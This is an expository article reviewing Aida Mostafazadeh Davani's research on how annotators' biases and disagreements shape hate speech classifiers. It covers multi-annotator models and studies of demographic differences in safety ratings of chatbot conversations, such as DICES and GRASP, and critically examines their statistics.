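# Aida Mostafazadeh Davani on annotator disagreement and cultural perspectives in safety labels

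## Her background and how annotators' biases reach hate speech classifiers

Aida Mostafazadeh Davani is a computer scientist at Google Research who studies how the people who label text and images shape the AI systems built on their labels. Developers train safety classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "hateful" and "acceptable", on examples that people have already labelled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare or score a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people preferred. Many safety tests also treat human labels as the correct answers. If the people who supply the labels share a blind spot, a classifier can learn it, and a test that relies on similar people will probably not reveal it.

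Davani earned her first two degrees in software engineering at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and began a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California (USC) in 2017. There she worked in the Computational Social Science lab under Morteza Dehghani, who teaches both psychology and computer science. In *USC Student Develops AI Tools To Tackle Hate Speech, Hate Crimes*, Dawson (2020) quotes her doubting that machine learning can find biases on its own: "We first have to know these biases exist." According to her website, she interned with Google's Ethical AI team in 2021, defended her dissertation in April 2022 and joined Google Research that August. The dissertation, "Integrating Annotator Biases into Modeling Subjective Language Classification Tasks", addresses the same problem as most of her later work.

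### From labels to a classifier

An annotator is a person who reads an item, such as a social media post, and labels it according to written instructions. People differ and make mistakes, so dataset builders usually have several annotators label each item and keep the label most of them chose, a method called majority vote. If two annotators choose "hate" and one chooses "not hate", the item is labeled "hate" and the training data omits the dissenting label.

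Most of the classifiers described below start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned to represent words in context as numbers by being trained to fill in missing words across a large body of text. To turn it into a hate speech classifier, researchers fine-tune it by adding an output layer with two options, hate and not hate, and continuing to train it on labelled posts until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In this step they treat the merged label as the truth, whatever prejudices went into it. The scores below are for classifiers from around 2020, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then.

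### Two datasets from USC

Davani helped to build two of the datasets on which this work is based. The first consists of posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022) describes 27,665 posts, each labelled by at least three annotators. The eighteen annotators, who produced 91,967 labels, were psychology undergraduates who had studied a coding manual and passed a test of about thirty messages. They labelled "hate-based rhetoric", a category that the researchers assembled from legal precedent, earlier coding schemes and definitions in psychology and sociology. Its short definition covers language meant to attack a group's dignity by inciting violence or hatred. Annotators marked dehumanising and violent speech separately, and recorded which group a post targeted.

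The second dataset covers moral language more broadly. It uses moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement draws on a few basic concerns whose importance varies from person to person. This version has five, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. (The questionnaire in Davani's later 21-country study splits fairness into equality and proportionality, making six.) For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) had 13 trained undergraduates label 35,108 tweets for the ten virtues and vices. The tweets covered seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy.

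Those 13 people were far from representative of the country. Ten placed themselves on the liberal side and two on the conservative side. On a scale from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. A tweet received a moral label if at least half of its annotators chose it. Hoover and colleagues told annotators to aim for consistency but not to suppress their own judgement to reach agreement. They published each annotator's political and moral profile alongside the labels. They suspected that ideology affected the labelling of political tweets, but had not yet incorporated the profiles into their own research.

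Labels like these are also used outside content moderation. In *Morally Homogeneous Networks and Radicalism*, Atari, Davani and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on 7,692 hand-labelled Gab posts and ran them over about 25 million more. Users whose moral language was one standard deviation closer to their cluster's average posted hate speech at a 30% higher rate. In three experiments with 1,431 participants, leading people to believe that a group shared their moral views raised their radical intentions. The Gab result depends on a hate speech classifier, so any slant in the labels could carry over into the social science. That classifier had an F1 score of 60 (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and balances missed hate against false alarms).

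### Stereotypes in annotators, labels and errors

Davani's most direct attempt to trace that slant is *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses the stereotype content model from social psychology, in which stereotypes of social groups vary mainly in warmth (how friendly and trustworthy a group seems) and competence (how capable it seems). It reports three studies, one for each stage at which a stereotype might enter a classifier.

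The first study examined individual annotators. The researchers recruited 1,228 US adults, balanced by age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and kept the 857 who passed checks on their understanding of the task. These novice annotators used 8-point scales to rate a typical member of each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. The researchers combined the ratings for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness into a warmth score and used the intelligence rating as the competence score. Each novice then labelled 56 Gab posts, seven about each group. The researchers had picked posts on which the corpus's own annotators disagreed.

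For each pairing of annotator and group, they measured how many posts the annotator called hateful, how often the annotator disagreed with the others, and how readily the annotator saw hate in general. They estimated this last measure with the Rasch model, which is used in educational testing to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Because hate speech labels have no agreed right answers, "ability" here means a tendency to answer "hate", and "difficulty" means how harmless a post seems. They then related each measure to the stereotype ratings using a multilevel model, a regression that separates variation due to items, individuals and the groups they belong to.

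Annotators labeled more posts as hateful when the posts were about groups they considered competent. Each extra point of competence was associated with 3.0% more hate labels (β = 0.03, p < .001) and a higher Rasch tendency (β = 0.07, p < .001). Warmth had no significant association with any of the three measures. The effect on labels is small: rating a group at the top of the competence scale instead of the bottom implies about 23% more hate labels, or between three and four of the seven posts about a group instead of three.

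The association with disagreement looks larger. The odds of disagreeing with other annotators fell by about a quarter with each point of competence (β = −0.29). The paper's formula for this measure counts the people an annotator agreed with, but the result is described as disagreement in the text and conclusions. The formula is probably the mistake, since the second study used a different one and found an association in the same direction. Davani and colleagues suggest that novices tend to overlook attacks on groups they regard as incompetent. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it directly.

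For the second study, the researchers used the merged labels of the whole Gab Hate Corpus. They had no stereotype ratings for this stage, so they estimated what they call normative stereotypes, the ones embedded in ordinary language. They used GloVe representations drawn from English Wikipedia, which encode each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. They then averaged each group name's similarity to 192 words about competence and to 184 words about warmth. "Man" scored highest on competence (0.22) and "elder" on warmth (0.19).

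They calculated disagreement on a post as the share of annotator pairs whose labels differ. With $n_1$ votes for hate and $n_0$ against, that is

$$d = \frac{n_1 n_0}{\binom{n_1+n_0}{2}}$$

so a two-to-one split gives 2/3 and a unanimous vote gives 0. Across 5,535 posts that named a group, annotators disagreed less where the group scored higher on competence (β = −5.27) or warmth (β = −2.62). These coefficients describe a full one-point difference, which no two groups come near. A gap of 0.1 in competence corresponds to roughly 41% lower odds of disagreement.

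The majority vote was less likely to be "hate" when a post named a group with a high competence score (β = −7.77, p = .025), whereas novices in the first study had found more hate in posts about such groups. The paper offers two explanations. The corpus annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training stressed the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups. The corpus is also a sample of what Gab users wrote, and they may have directed more hate at groups with low competence scores. The second explanation does not require annotator bias, and the data cannot separate the two. The disagreement result seems more robust than the result for hate labels, since it held for both novices and trained annotators.

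In the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier: BERT, a closely related model called RoBERTa, and a support vector machine, an older method based on word frequencies. They trained each one 100 times on a random 80% of the corpus and tested it on the remaining 5,533 posts. Average F1 was about 48 for BERT and RoBERTa and 35 for the support vector machine. BERT's false-positive ratio, its rate of marking harmless posts as hate, averaged 0.58 across group names and ranged from 0.03 for "Buddhist" to 1.00 for "bisexual".

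All three classifiers produced more false positives for groups stereotyped as colder and less competent. For BERT, a one-point rise in a group's competence score was associated with 20.3% fewer false positives, and a one-point rise in warmth with 8.4% fewer. The classifiers differed in which hate speech they missed. BERT and the support vector machine missed more when the target group's competence score was low, while RoBERTa missed slightly more when the score was high.

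Some of these figures rest on very little text. "Non-binary" appears in only 13 of the 553,300 test predictions, which probably means one post was tested 13 times. Testing the same posts repeatedly also makes the p-values smaller than they should be. A more serious problem is that the researchers counted any disagreement with the majority vote as an error. If two of three annotators rejected the label "hate" and the classifier applied it, that counted as a false positive, even though the third annotator had chosen the same label.

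The three studies support a link between stereotypes and classifier errors, but they do not directly show that the classifier learned the stereotypes from annotators. The novices in the first study did not label the corpus, and BERT could have learned the same stereotypes from its pretraining text. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that all the evidence comes from one English-language dataset and US participants.

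### Two repairs and their limits

While this work was under way, the USC group also tried to correct the classifiers directly. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin et al., 2020), on which Davani is third author, starts from the familiar problem that words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "black" occur so often in hateful training posts that their mere presence can trigger a hate label. In one example, a fine-tuned BERT classified a New York Times sentence as hate speech. The sentence was about ethnic hatred in Africa and ended with "black against black".

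Their repair first measures how much a word contributes by itself. Take "black" in that sentence. A language model generates many alternative wordings for the text around it. For each version the researchers compute the classifier's score for hate over non-hate, $s(x)$, then mask the word "black" and compute the score again. The average drop is the word's importance:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(x) - s(x \setminus p)\,]$$

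Because the surrounding words vary, the average measures what "black" adds regardless of context. The researchers then fine-tune the classifier with an extra penalty, $\alpha \sum \phi(w)^2$, summed over the group names in each post. A large contribution from "black" alone raises the training loss. To keep the loss down, the classifier has to rely on other words, such as insults and dehumanising descriptions, and on how they combine with the group name. The newspaper sentence contains no insult, so a classifier trained this way is less likely to flag it.

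Kennedy and colleagues applied the penalty to 25 group names and tested the resulting classifier on Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained those names. They assumed that none of the articles contained hate speech. The table shows averages over ten training runs. The F1 scores can't be compared with those in the stereotype study, because this test set contained a much higher share of hate speech.

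| Classifier trained on the Gab Hate Corpus | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| BERT with group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| BERT with weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| BERT with strong penalty (α = 1.0) | 66.7 | 90.1 |

Deleting the names removes most of the false alarms, but the classifier then misses some real hate speech. The strong penalty works as well on the news articles and lowers performance less on Gab. The weak penalty appears to improve results on both, though its gain of 1.6 points in F1 is smaller than BERT's variation between runs (3.1 points). The classifiers still miss hate that depends on background knowledge. The researchers mention a post that reports Donald Trump's description of Haiti and other places as "shitholes" and then, without adding an attack of its own, remarks that he was telling the truth.

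A year later, the group tried swapping the names of social groups in sentences, based on counterfactual fairness, the idea that a classifier's output should stay the same if only the group mentioned changes. Earlier methods applied this to every possible swap. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) object that some swaps change what a sentence means. Their example is a post demanding that Mexicans go back to their countries, which it describes with an obscenity. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves it the same kind of hate speech, but with "women" the sentence hardly makes sense, so training a classifier to score that version the same as the original would teach it something false.

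The method substitutes each of 77 group names and uses GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019, to compute the probability of each resulting sentence. It keeps only the versions that are at least as probable as the original. Fine-tuning then penalizes any difference between the classifier's raw scores on the original and on the remaining versions. In the example, "Hispanics" is meant to pass the filter and "women" is meant to fail it, so only the "Hispanics" version has to receive a score similar to the original's.

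To check the filter, Davani and colleagues blanked out the group name in 500 posts where GPT-2 had ranked the original name as the most probable. Three annotators picked the right name from four options 75% of the time, against 25% by chance. On a harder task, choosing which of two swaps better preserved a post, they matched the filter 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. The annotators had co-written the paper, which weakens the test.

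The trained classifier did better on most measures. On simple template sentences, where the group name should make no difference, the average gap between swapped versions fell from 1.99 to 0.87 for the Gab data, with F1 unchanged at 73.3. For a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the gap fell from 1.16 to 0.53 and F1 rose from 78.5 to 82.0, but rates of correctly detected hate became slightly less equal across groups. The gaps also shrank on stereotypical sentences. The paper reports this as an improvement, which is hard to reconcile with its premise that such sentences may deserve different scores for different groups.

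The filter may discard good swaps, because a rare group name lowers a sentence's probability whatever the sentence means. GPT-2's probabilities also blend the stereotypes of everyone whose writing it was trained on, so we can't tell from them who holds which stereotype. In later work, *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues (2025) describe a stereotype by its target group, the attribute attached to that group, how the two are linked, the context, and the group that perceives it. Under this framework, a test item that pairs a nationality with laziness is incomplete unless it also specifies which people commonly hold that belief.

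Both repairs change the classifier but not the labels. Suppose two of three annotators see nothing wrong with an attack on immigrants. The majority vote labels the post harmless, and penalizing the word "immigrants" or swapping in another group's name doesn't change that label. If a classifier flags the post, testing will still count that as an error. Correcting this requires the annotators' separate labels, which the majority vote discards. Davani's multi-annotator models use these labels and predict each annotator's label separately.

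## Modelling each annotator instead of the majority vote

### What a majority vote discards

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives three arguments against merging labels before training. The most familiar is that merging removes dissenting labels, which matters most for views that few people hold. Suppose one annotator in ten recognises a certain coded insult, and three randomly chosen annotators label each post. At least two of the three will recognise the insult less than 3% of the time, so a majority vote will label nearly every post that contains it as harmless in the training data.

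Merging also makes labels inconsistent, because different people label similar posts. Two strict annotators and a lenient one might label a joke about immigrants "hate" by majority vote, while two lenient annotators and a strict one label a nearly identical joke "not hate". All six people may have applied their own standards consistently, but the classifier is trained on contradictory labels.

One person's labels are related to each other. Someone who has called twenty posts with a certain slur harmless will probably say the same about the next one. Researchers call disagreement that follows such a pattern systematic disagreement, as opposed to random error. A model can learn the pattern if each label is stored with its annotator's identifier, but a majority vote removes the identifiers. Perspectivism is the view that these differences are information worth keeping and modelling.

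Merging labels into a majority vote matters more when the vote represents some annotators much better than others. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured this unevenness for eight labelling tasks. One used the Gab Hate Corpus, one used 14,071 tweets that 1,481 people had labelled for sentiment, and six used GoEmotions, a set of 58,011 Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled for emotions such as joy and disgust. They compared each annotator's labels with the majority vote using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

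For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority vote. Agreement was also very low for about a third of the sentiment annotators, more than 450 people. Each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority, so these agreement scores are, if anything, too high. But kappa tends to be low for rare labels such as disgust, and some of these annotators may have been careless, as the paper acknowledges.

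The evidence about social groups is weaker. In the sentiment data, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37 (p = .03), but the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26, so the groups overlap heavily. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. The test for race implies about 2,390 data points, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. If the analysis counted some people more than once, the p-value is too small.

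Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset developers release annotator-level labels, preferably with anonymous identifiers, and add demographic information where they can do so responsibly. They also ask developers to document how they recruited and selected annotators and assigned items to them. Some datasets already include the share of votes for each label. These shares show which posts are contested, but not whether the same person keeps dissenting.

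### Three designs for a multi-annotator model

The labels in a dataset form a matrix with one row for each post and one column for each annotator. Most entries are missing because each annotator labels only some of the posts. Based on counts from Prabhakaran and colleagues, annotators filled about 17% of the matrix for the Gab Hate Corpus, 4% for GoEmotions and 0.3% for the sentiment data.

*Dealing with Disagreements* compares three ways to train on such a matrix. An ensemble trains a separate classifier on each annotator's column. A multi-label model is a single classifier whose output layer gives a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each annotator. A multi-task model also shares one encoder, the part that turns text into numbers, but adds a small output layer of its own for each annotator, called a head. Training minimises

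$$L=\sum_i\sum_{j\in A_i}\ell\big(y_{ij},\,p_j(x_i)\big)$$

where $A_i$ is the set of annotators who labelled post $i$, $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s label, $p_j(x_i)$ is the prediction of that annotator's head, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A missing label adds nothing to the sum, so nobody has to guess it. Every available label still adjusts the shared encoder, so a head with little data of its own benefits from everyone else's.

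The model classifies a new post by taking a vote across the predictions of all its heads. On the Gab data, each label therefore reflects 18 simulated annotators instead of whichever three or four people happened to receive the post, which addresses the inconsistency that merging creates.

| Model | F1 on the Gab Hate Corpus | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote baseline | 57.32 | 20.5 |
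| Ensemble | 53.54 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.94 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.49 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model beat the baseline by about two points and took 9% longer to train. The ensemble took nearly eight times as long as the baseline and did worst, probably because each of its classifiers was trained on only the roughly 5,000 posts that one person had labelled.

The results for emotions are less favourable. With all 82 GoEmotions annotators, the multi-task model beat the baseline on two of six emotions. With only the 53 most active annotators it was ahead on four, and the ranges of scores largely overlapped. The abstract's claim of "same or better performance" across all seven tasks is fair for emotions if overlapping ranges count as a tie, but "better" depends mostly on the Gab data. The model improved when the researchers left out the 29 least active annotators, evidently because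 heads need a good number of labels to be useful. This is awkward for a method meant to keep views that would otherwise disappear.

These comparisons treat the majority vote as the right answer and measure how well the separate heads reproduce it. A model could therefore represent dissenting annotators much better than the baseline without scoring any higher. The practical case for the method is that it takes little extra computation and provides information that a single-label classifier doesn't have.

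### Using disagreement as uncertainty

One such piece of information is how far the heads disagree. If $n_1$ heads vote yes and $n_0$ vote no, the model's uncertainty is the variance of their votes:

$$u=\frac{n_1 n_0}{(n_1+n_0)^2}$$

One yes among three votes gives a variance of 2/9, or 0.222. Seven yes votes among 18 heads give 77/324, or 0.238. The variance ranges from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.25 for an even split.

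Mean uncertainty was 0.049 for correct predictions and 0.170 for wrong ones. When one of the 18 heads disagrees with the rest, uncertainty is 0.052, and when four do, it is 0.173. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also found that this measure tracks disagreement among the real annotators better than traditional uncertainty estimates do. They propose using it to identify decisions that a classifier should not make alone. A platform could let the classifier handle posts on which the heads agree and send the rest to human reviewers.

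Part of the gap between 0.049 and 0.170 is expected. When annotators are evenly divided about a post, its majority label depends on who happened to receive it, and a model that predicts the other label counts as wrong. The case for human review still holds, because contested posts are the ones a person should see. A more serious limitation is that the heads' predictions can differ only where the annotators' labels did. Where all 18 annotators share a blind spot, the model's estimated uncertainty will probably be close to zero.

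### Scale and misuse

Giving every annotator a separate head is manageable even for datasets with thousands of annotators, because each head is tiny compared with the encoder. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained a multi-task model with 5,002 heads. Although their annotators had labelled only about 22 comments each, the model did far better than a weak baseline that calls every comment toxic.

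A shortage of labels is harder to overcome. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that individual GoEmotions annotators labelled between three and 4,800 comments. A head can't learn much about a person from three comments. The 2022 paper suggested grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group a head, which Belay and colleagues have since tested.

*Dealing with Disagreements* warns that separate heads could also make it easier to suppress dissent. An operator who dislikes certain annotators' verdicts could reduce the weight of their heads and still advertise the system as representing everyone. Majority voting doesn't protect dissenters either, since outvoted annotators have no influence on the label. With separate heads, an auditor could at least check the weights if the operator disclosed them.

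### Whether demographic groups help prediction

If people from the same demographic group label similarly, a model could pool their labels and need fewer from each person. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested this by extending Davani's multi-task model. The "ecological fallacy" in their paper's title is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from their group's average.

They used 111,780 toxicity labels that annotators in the United States gave to 22,360 social media comments. They inserted an extra layer for each group between the shared encoder and the heads, for example one for women and one for men, and did the same for age, education and sexual orientation. Extra layers might help simply by making the model bigger, so they also trained a control version with annotators shuffled randomly among the groups.

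For women, the average macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the "toxic" and "non-toxic" labels) was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with random groups. For men, the figures were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. None of the differences was significant for any group. This suggests that group membership adds little once a model has a person's own labels, but it doesn't mean that groups label alike. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that they tested one attribute at a time, and that group layers might help more with comments about the groups themselves.

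In a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested demographic attributes in combination. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model, on five tasks with 2,614 annotators. Adding an annotator's age, gender, race and education to the input slightly improved the model's predictions. Adding the annotator's identifier improved them much more, and adding both was no better than the identifier alone. For annotators who had not appeared in the training data, neither meaningfully improved predictions over the text alone.

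The small gain from demographics came mainly from people whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the data, so the attributes identified them individually. Publishing even these ordinary attributes beside annotator-level labels can therefore compromise privacy by singling people out. Davani's models need only an anonymous identifier for each annotator, so a developer can release enough data to train them without any demographics, but outsiders could not then check which groups the annotators came from.

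Not every study agrees. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which adding demographics to the text improved predictions, while adding annotator identifiers made them worse. The difference may come from the datasets or the model designs. *Who and What?* (2026) concluded that much of the variation in labels may come from how individuals react to particular items, more than from annotator characteristics or items alone. The present evidence suggests that a few of an annotator's labels are much more useful to a model than her age, gender and education.

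### When one rule should apply

Multi-annotator models are useful only if the disagreement is worth keeping. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) argue that this depends on what a dataset is for. In descriptive annotation, annotators report what they believe, which suits research into how views differ. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written rule, which suits a company that has to enforce one content policy. If an annotator departs from such a policy, either the annotator has made a mistake or the policy is unclear, and a model with a separate head for each annotator would preserve any such mistake.

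To show that instructions affect agreement, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets. They asked one group whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.20. A second group received detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. A control group received only a short definition of hate speech and scored 0.15, so a definition alone did not make people apply a common standard.

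The Gab Hate Corpus doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its annotators worked from a coding manual, which is prescriptive, but Belay and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.28. Hate is rare in the corpus, which tends to lower kappa. Even so, the 18 heads in Davani's model have probably learned both differences in annotators' values and differences in how they read the manual, and these can't be separated using the labels alone. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) has annotators record which guideline each label rests on, which would show whether two people applied different rules or applied the same rule differently.

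A written rule can also leave out minority views, because somebody has to choose the rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that it can exclude marginalised people if they have no part in writing it. The advantage is that outsiders can read the rule and object to it.

### Where modelling stands now

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 120 works on annotator disagreement and sorts the models into three families. The oldest assumes that each item has one hidden correct label and treats disagreement as error. Models with a separate head for each annotator, such as Davani's, do not make that assumption. A newer family represents each annotator as a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, and feeds it into a shared predictor along with the text. Embeddings work better when there are thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few items. The survey finds that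 the most successful models use partial pooling, which shares information between annotators without treating them as identical. It also cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time, which limits how accurately any model can predict an individual's labels.

Some of the newest work models demographic groups again. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) combines a shared encoder with one embedding for the annotator's group and another for the group that a post is about. This design addresses the case where Orlikowski and colleagues expected group information to help most.

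Large language models offer a way to model annotators without training a head for each. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which teams predicted individual annotators' answers on four datasets, including ones on irony and sarcasm. The two best systems put examples of an annotator's past labels into a language model's prompt. The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), used ten examples per annotator. The winning team found that demographics had a negligible effect.

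The margins were modest, however. A baseline that always gave the most frequent label beat five of the nine systems. On the irony data, the baseline's error rate was 31.6%, compared with 28.9% for the winner. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether these systems can predict the labels of annotators they weren't trained on.

Belay and colleagues follow the 2022 proposal to group annotators by agreement. They calculate kappa for each pair of annotators on the items that both labelled, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group people who tend to agree. They take a majority vote within each cluster and train on the clusters, usually three, as if each were one annotator. They compare clusters with individual annotators on 15 datasets in several languages. With the multi-task design, clusters score higher on 11 datasets and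 lower on four.

On the Gab Hate Corpus, clusters reached a macro-F1 of 73.6, against 71.9 for individual heads and 47.4 for the majority-vote baseline. The 1.7-point gain over individual heads is smaller than the variation between runs, and Belay and colleagues took the result for individual heads from an earlier paper. The much larger gap to the baseline is probably misleading, because a classifier that labelled every post "not hate" would score about 47.5 on this corpus. The baseline therefore seems to have learned almost nothing about hate speech. On GoEmotions, clustering raised the ensemble's score from 46.9 to 60.4 but lowered the multi-label model's from 55.5 to 50.9.

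Clustering reduces computation and gives each head more data, but the vote within each cluster can again drop a minority view. An annotator who agrees with nobody still has to join one of the three clusters and will usually be outvoted there.

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) objects that all such methods, including Davani's, start from existing labels. They preserve the variation in those labels but do not address what determines how much variation the annotation process produces.

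## Measuring which groups disagree about the safety of chatbots and images

A developer has to choose annotators before anyone can model them separately, and by 2023 this choice affected much more than hate speech detection. Developers of chatbots and image generators pay people to judge whether the content these systems produce is safe. This is a broader question than whether a post is hateful, because a chatbot's answer may insult a group, give dangerous medical advice or repeat a false claim.

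With the usual three to five annotators per item, researchers can't tell whether groups of people judge answers differently. Suppose the only Black annotator out of five is also the only one to object to an answer. Many Black people may share the objection, or it may be one person's opinion. To find out which, researchers need many people from each group to rate the same items. They can then check whether members of a group agree with each other more than they agree with everyone else.

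### DICES and its many ratings per conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of this kind in *DICES Dataset*. They started from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. Each conversation had at most five turns, and annotators judged the chatbot's last reply.

The dataset has two parts. In the larger one, 173 annotators in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the smaller one, 123 annotators in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of these annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. Of the remaining 104, 57 were women and 47 were men; 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half belonged to Generation Z.

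Annotators of the smaller set answered 16 safety questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". A single "yes" made that person's overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

A trust and safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the annotators' majority vote on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. As a group, the annotators were therefore much more lenient than the experts, even though one "yes" in 16 answers was enough for an "unsafe" rating.

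A majority vote also hides differences between groups. In one conversation, a user proposes to "look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 annotators, 61 rated the reply unsafe, including 70% of the Black annotators but only 36% of the White ones. At those rates, a majority of three Black annotators would rate it unsafe about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three White annotators.

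### Separating people, conversations and groups

One striking conversation doesn't establish a pattern. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for patterns across both parts of DICES, using 101,286 overall ratings from 252 annotators. Their multilevel model assumes that behind each answer lies a continuous leaning towards "unsafe". For annotator $i$ and conversation $j$, that leaning is

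$$Q_{ij}=\alpha+a_i+c_j+\beta_1X_1+\dots+\beta_kX_k+\varepsilon$$

Here $a_i$ is how readily this person generally sees danger, and $c_j$ is how dangerous people generally find this conversation. The $X$ terms record group membership, and each $\beta$ estimates how much a group's ratings differ after accounting for the other terms. Without $a_i$, a few unusually strict people could make their whole group look strict.

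The basic version gives each demographic category one effect, so the effect of gender is the same in every ethnic group. The intersectional version lets the effect of gender, age or education vary by ethnicity. Women reported fewer risks than men among East Asian annotators but more among White and South Asian annotators, so these differences partly cancel out when averaged into a single gender effect.

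Ethnicity alone had no clear effect for the main groups, and the effect of gender had only a 38% chance of being large. Differences between groups defined by both ethnicity and gender were bigger. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, and that South Asian women were more likely to do so than White men or White women.

The estimate for South Asian women may partly reflect where they live. According to a later version of the study in the *Proceedings of NLPerspectives* (2024), the final models have no separate term for living in India or the United States, so the ethnicity variable also captures nationality.

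Some of the most dramatic estimates are for Indigenous annotators, of whom there were only ten. The chance that an Indigenous annotator called a conversation unsafe rose from 20% when experts rated its harm as benign to 53% when they rated it as extreme. For White annotators, the rise was 11 percentage points. Homan and colleagues also report that Indigenous annotators without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White annotators to rate content unsafe, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes the possibility of no difference.

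The findings on age are unusable as they stand because Homan and colleagues report in their results that older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings, but in their discussion that younger annotators were more likely to choose "unsafe".

Demographics also added little to the model's overall fit. A model that included only the annotator and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variance, and adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Letting the demographic effects intersect did not change the figure. The intersectional model helps describe which groups differ, but it doesn't predict ratings noticeably better than the simpler one.

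Davani did not co-author DICES or the multilevel study, but several of her regular collaborators did, and her later papers cite both. Her own work in this line of research begins with GRASP.

### GRASP and the group association index

A difference in average ratings shows that a group is stricter or more lenient. It doesn't show that its members object to the same conversations. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, with Davani as a co-author, measure this second property. They compare every pair of annotators inside a group and calculate Krippendorff's alpha:

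$$\text{agreement}=1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

They then do the same for pairs made up of one member and one outsider. The group association index (GAI) is the ratio of the two results:

$$\text{GAI}=\frac{\text{agreement inside the group}}{\text{agreement with outsiders}}$$

A GAI above 1 means a group's members agree with each other more than with outsiders. A value near 1 means group membership makes little difference to how much they agree.

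An invented example shows why both parts are necessary. If half of all ratings are "unsafe", two ratings picked at random differ 50% of the time. Retirees disagree with outsiders on 30% of conversations but with each other on only 20%. Their agreement is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.6 inside the group and 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.4 with outsiders, so their GAI is 1.5, which means they have a shared view of their own.

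Suppose nurses also disagree with outsiders on 30% of conversations, but each nurse disagrees on a different, random 30%. Two nurses then disagree with each other whenever exactly one of them disagrees with the outsiders, which happens on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of conversations. Agreement among nurses is 0.16, and their GAI is 0.4. The nurses differ from outsiders as much as the retirees do, but they share no position that a developer could represent.

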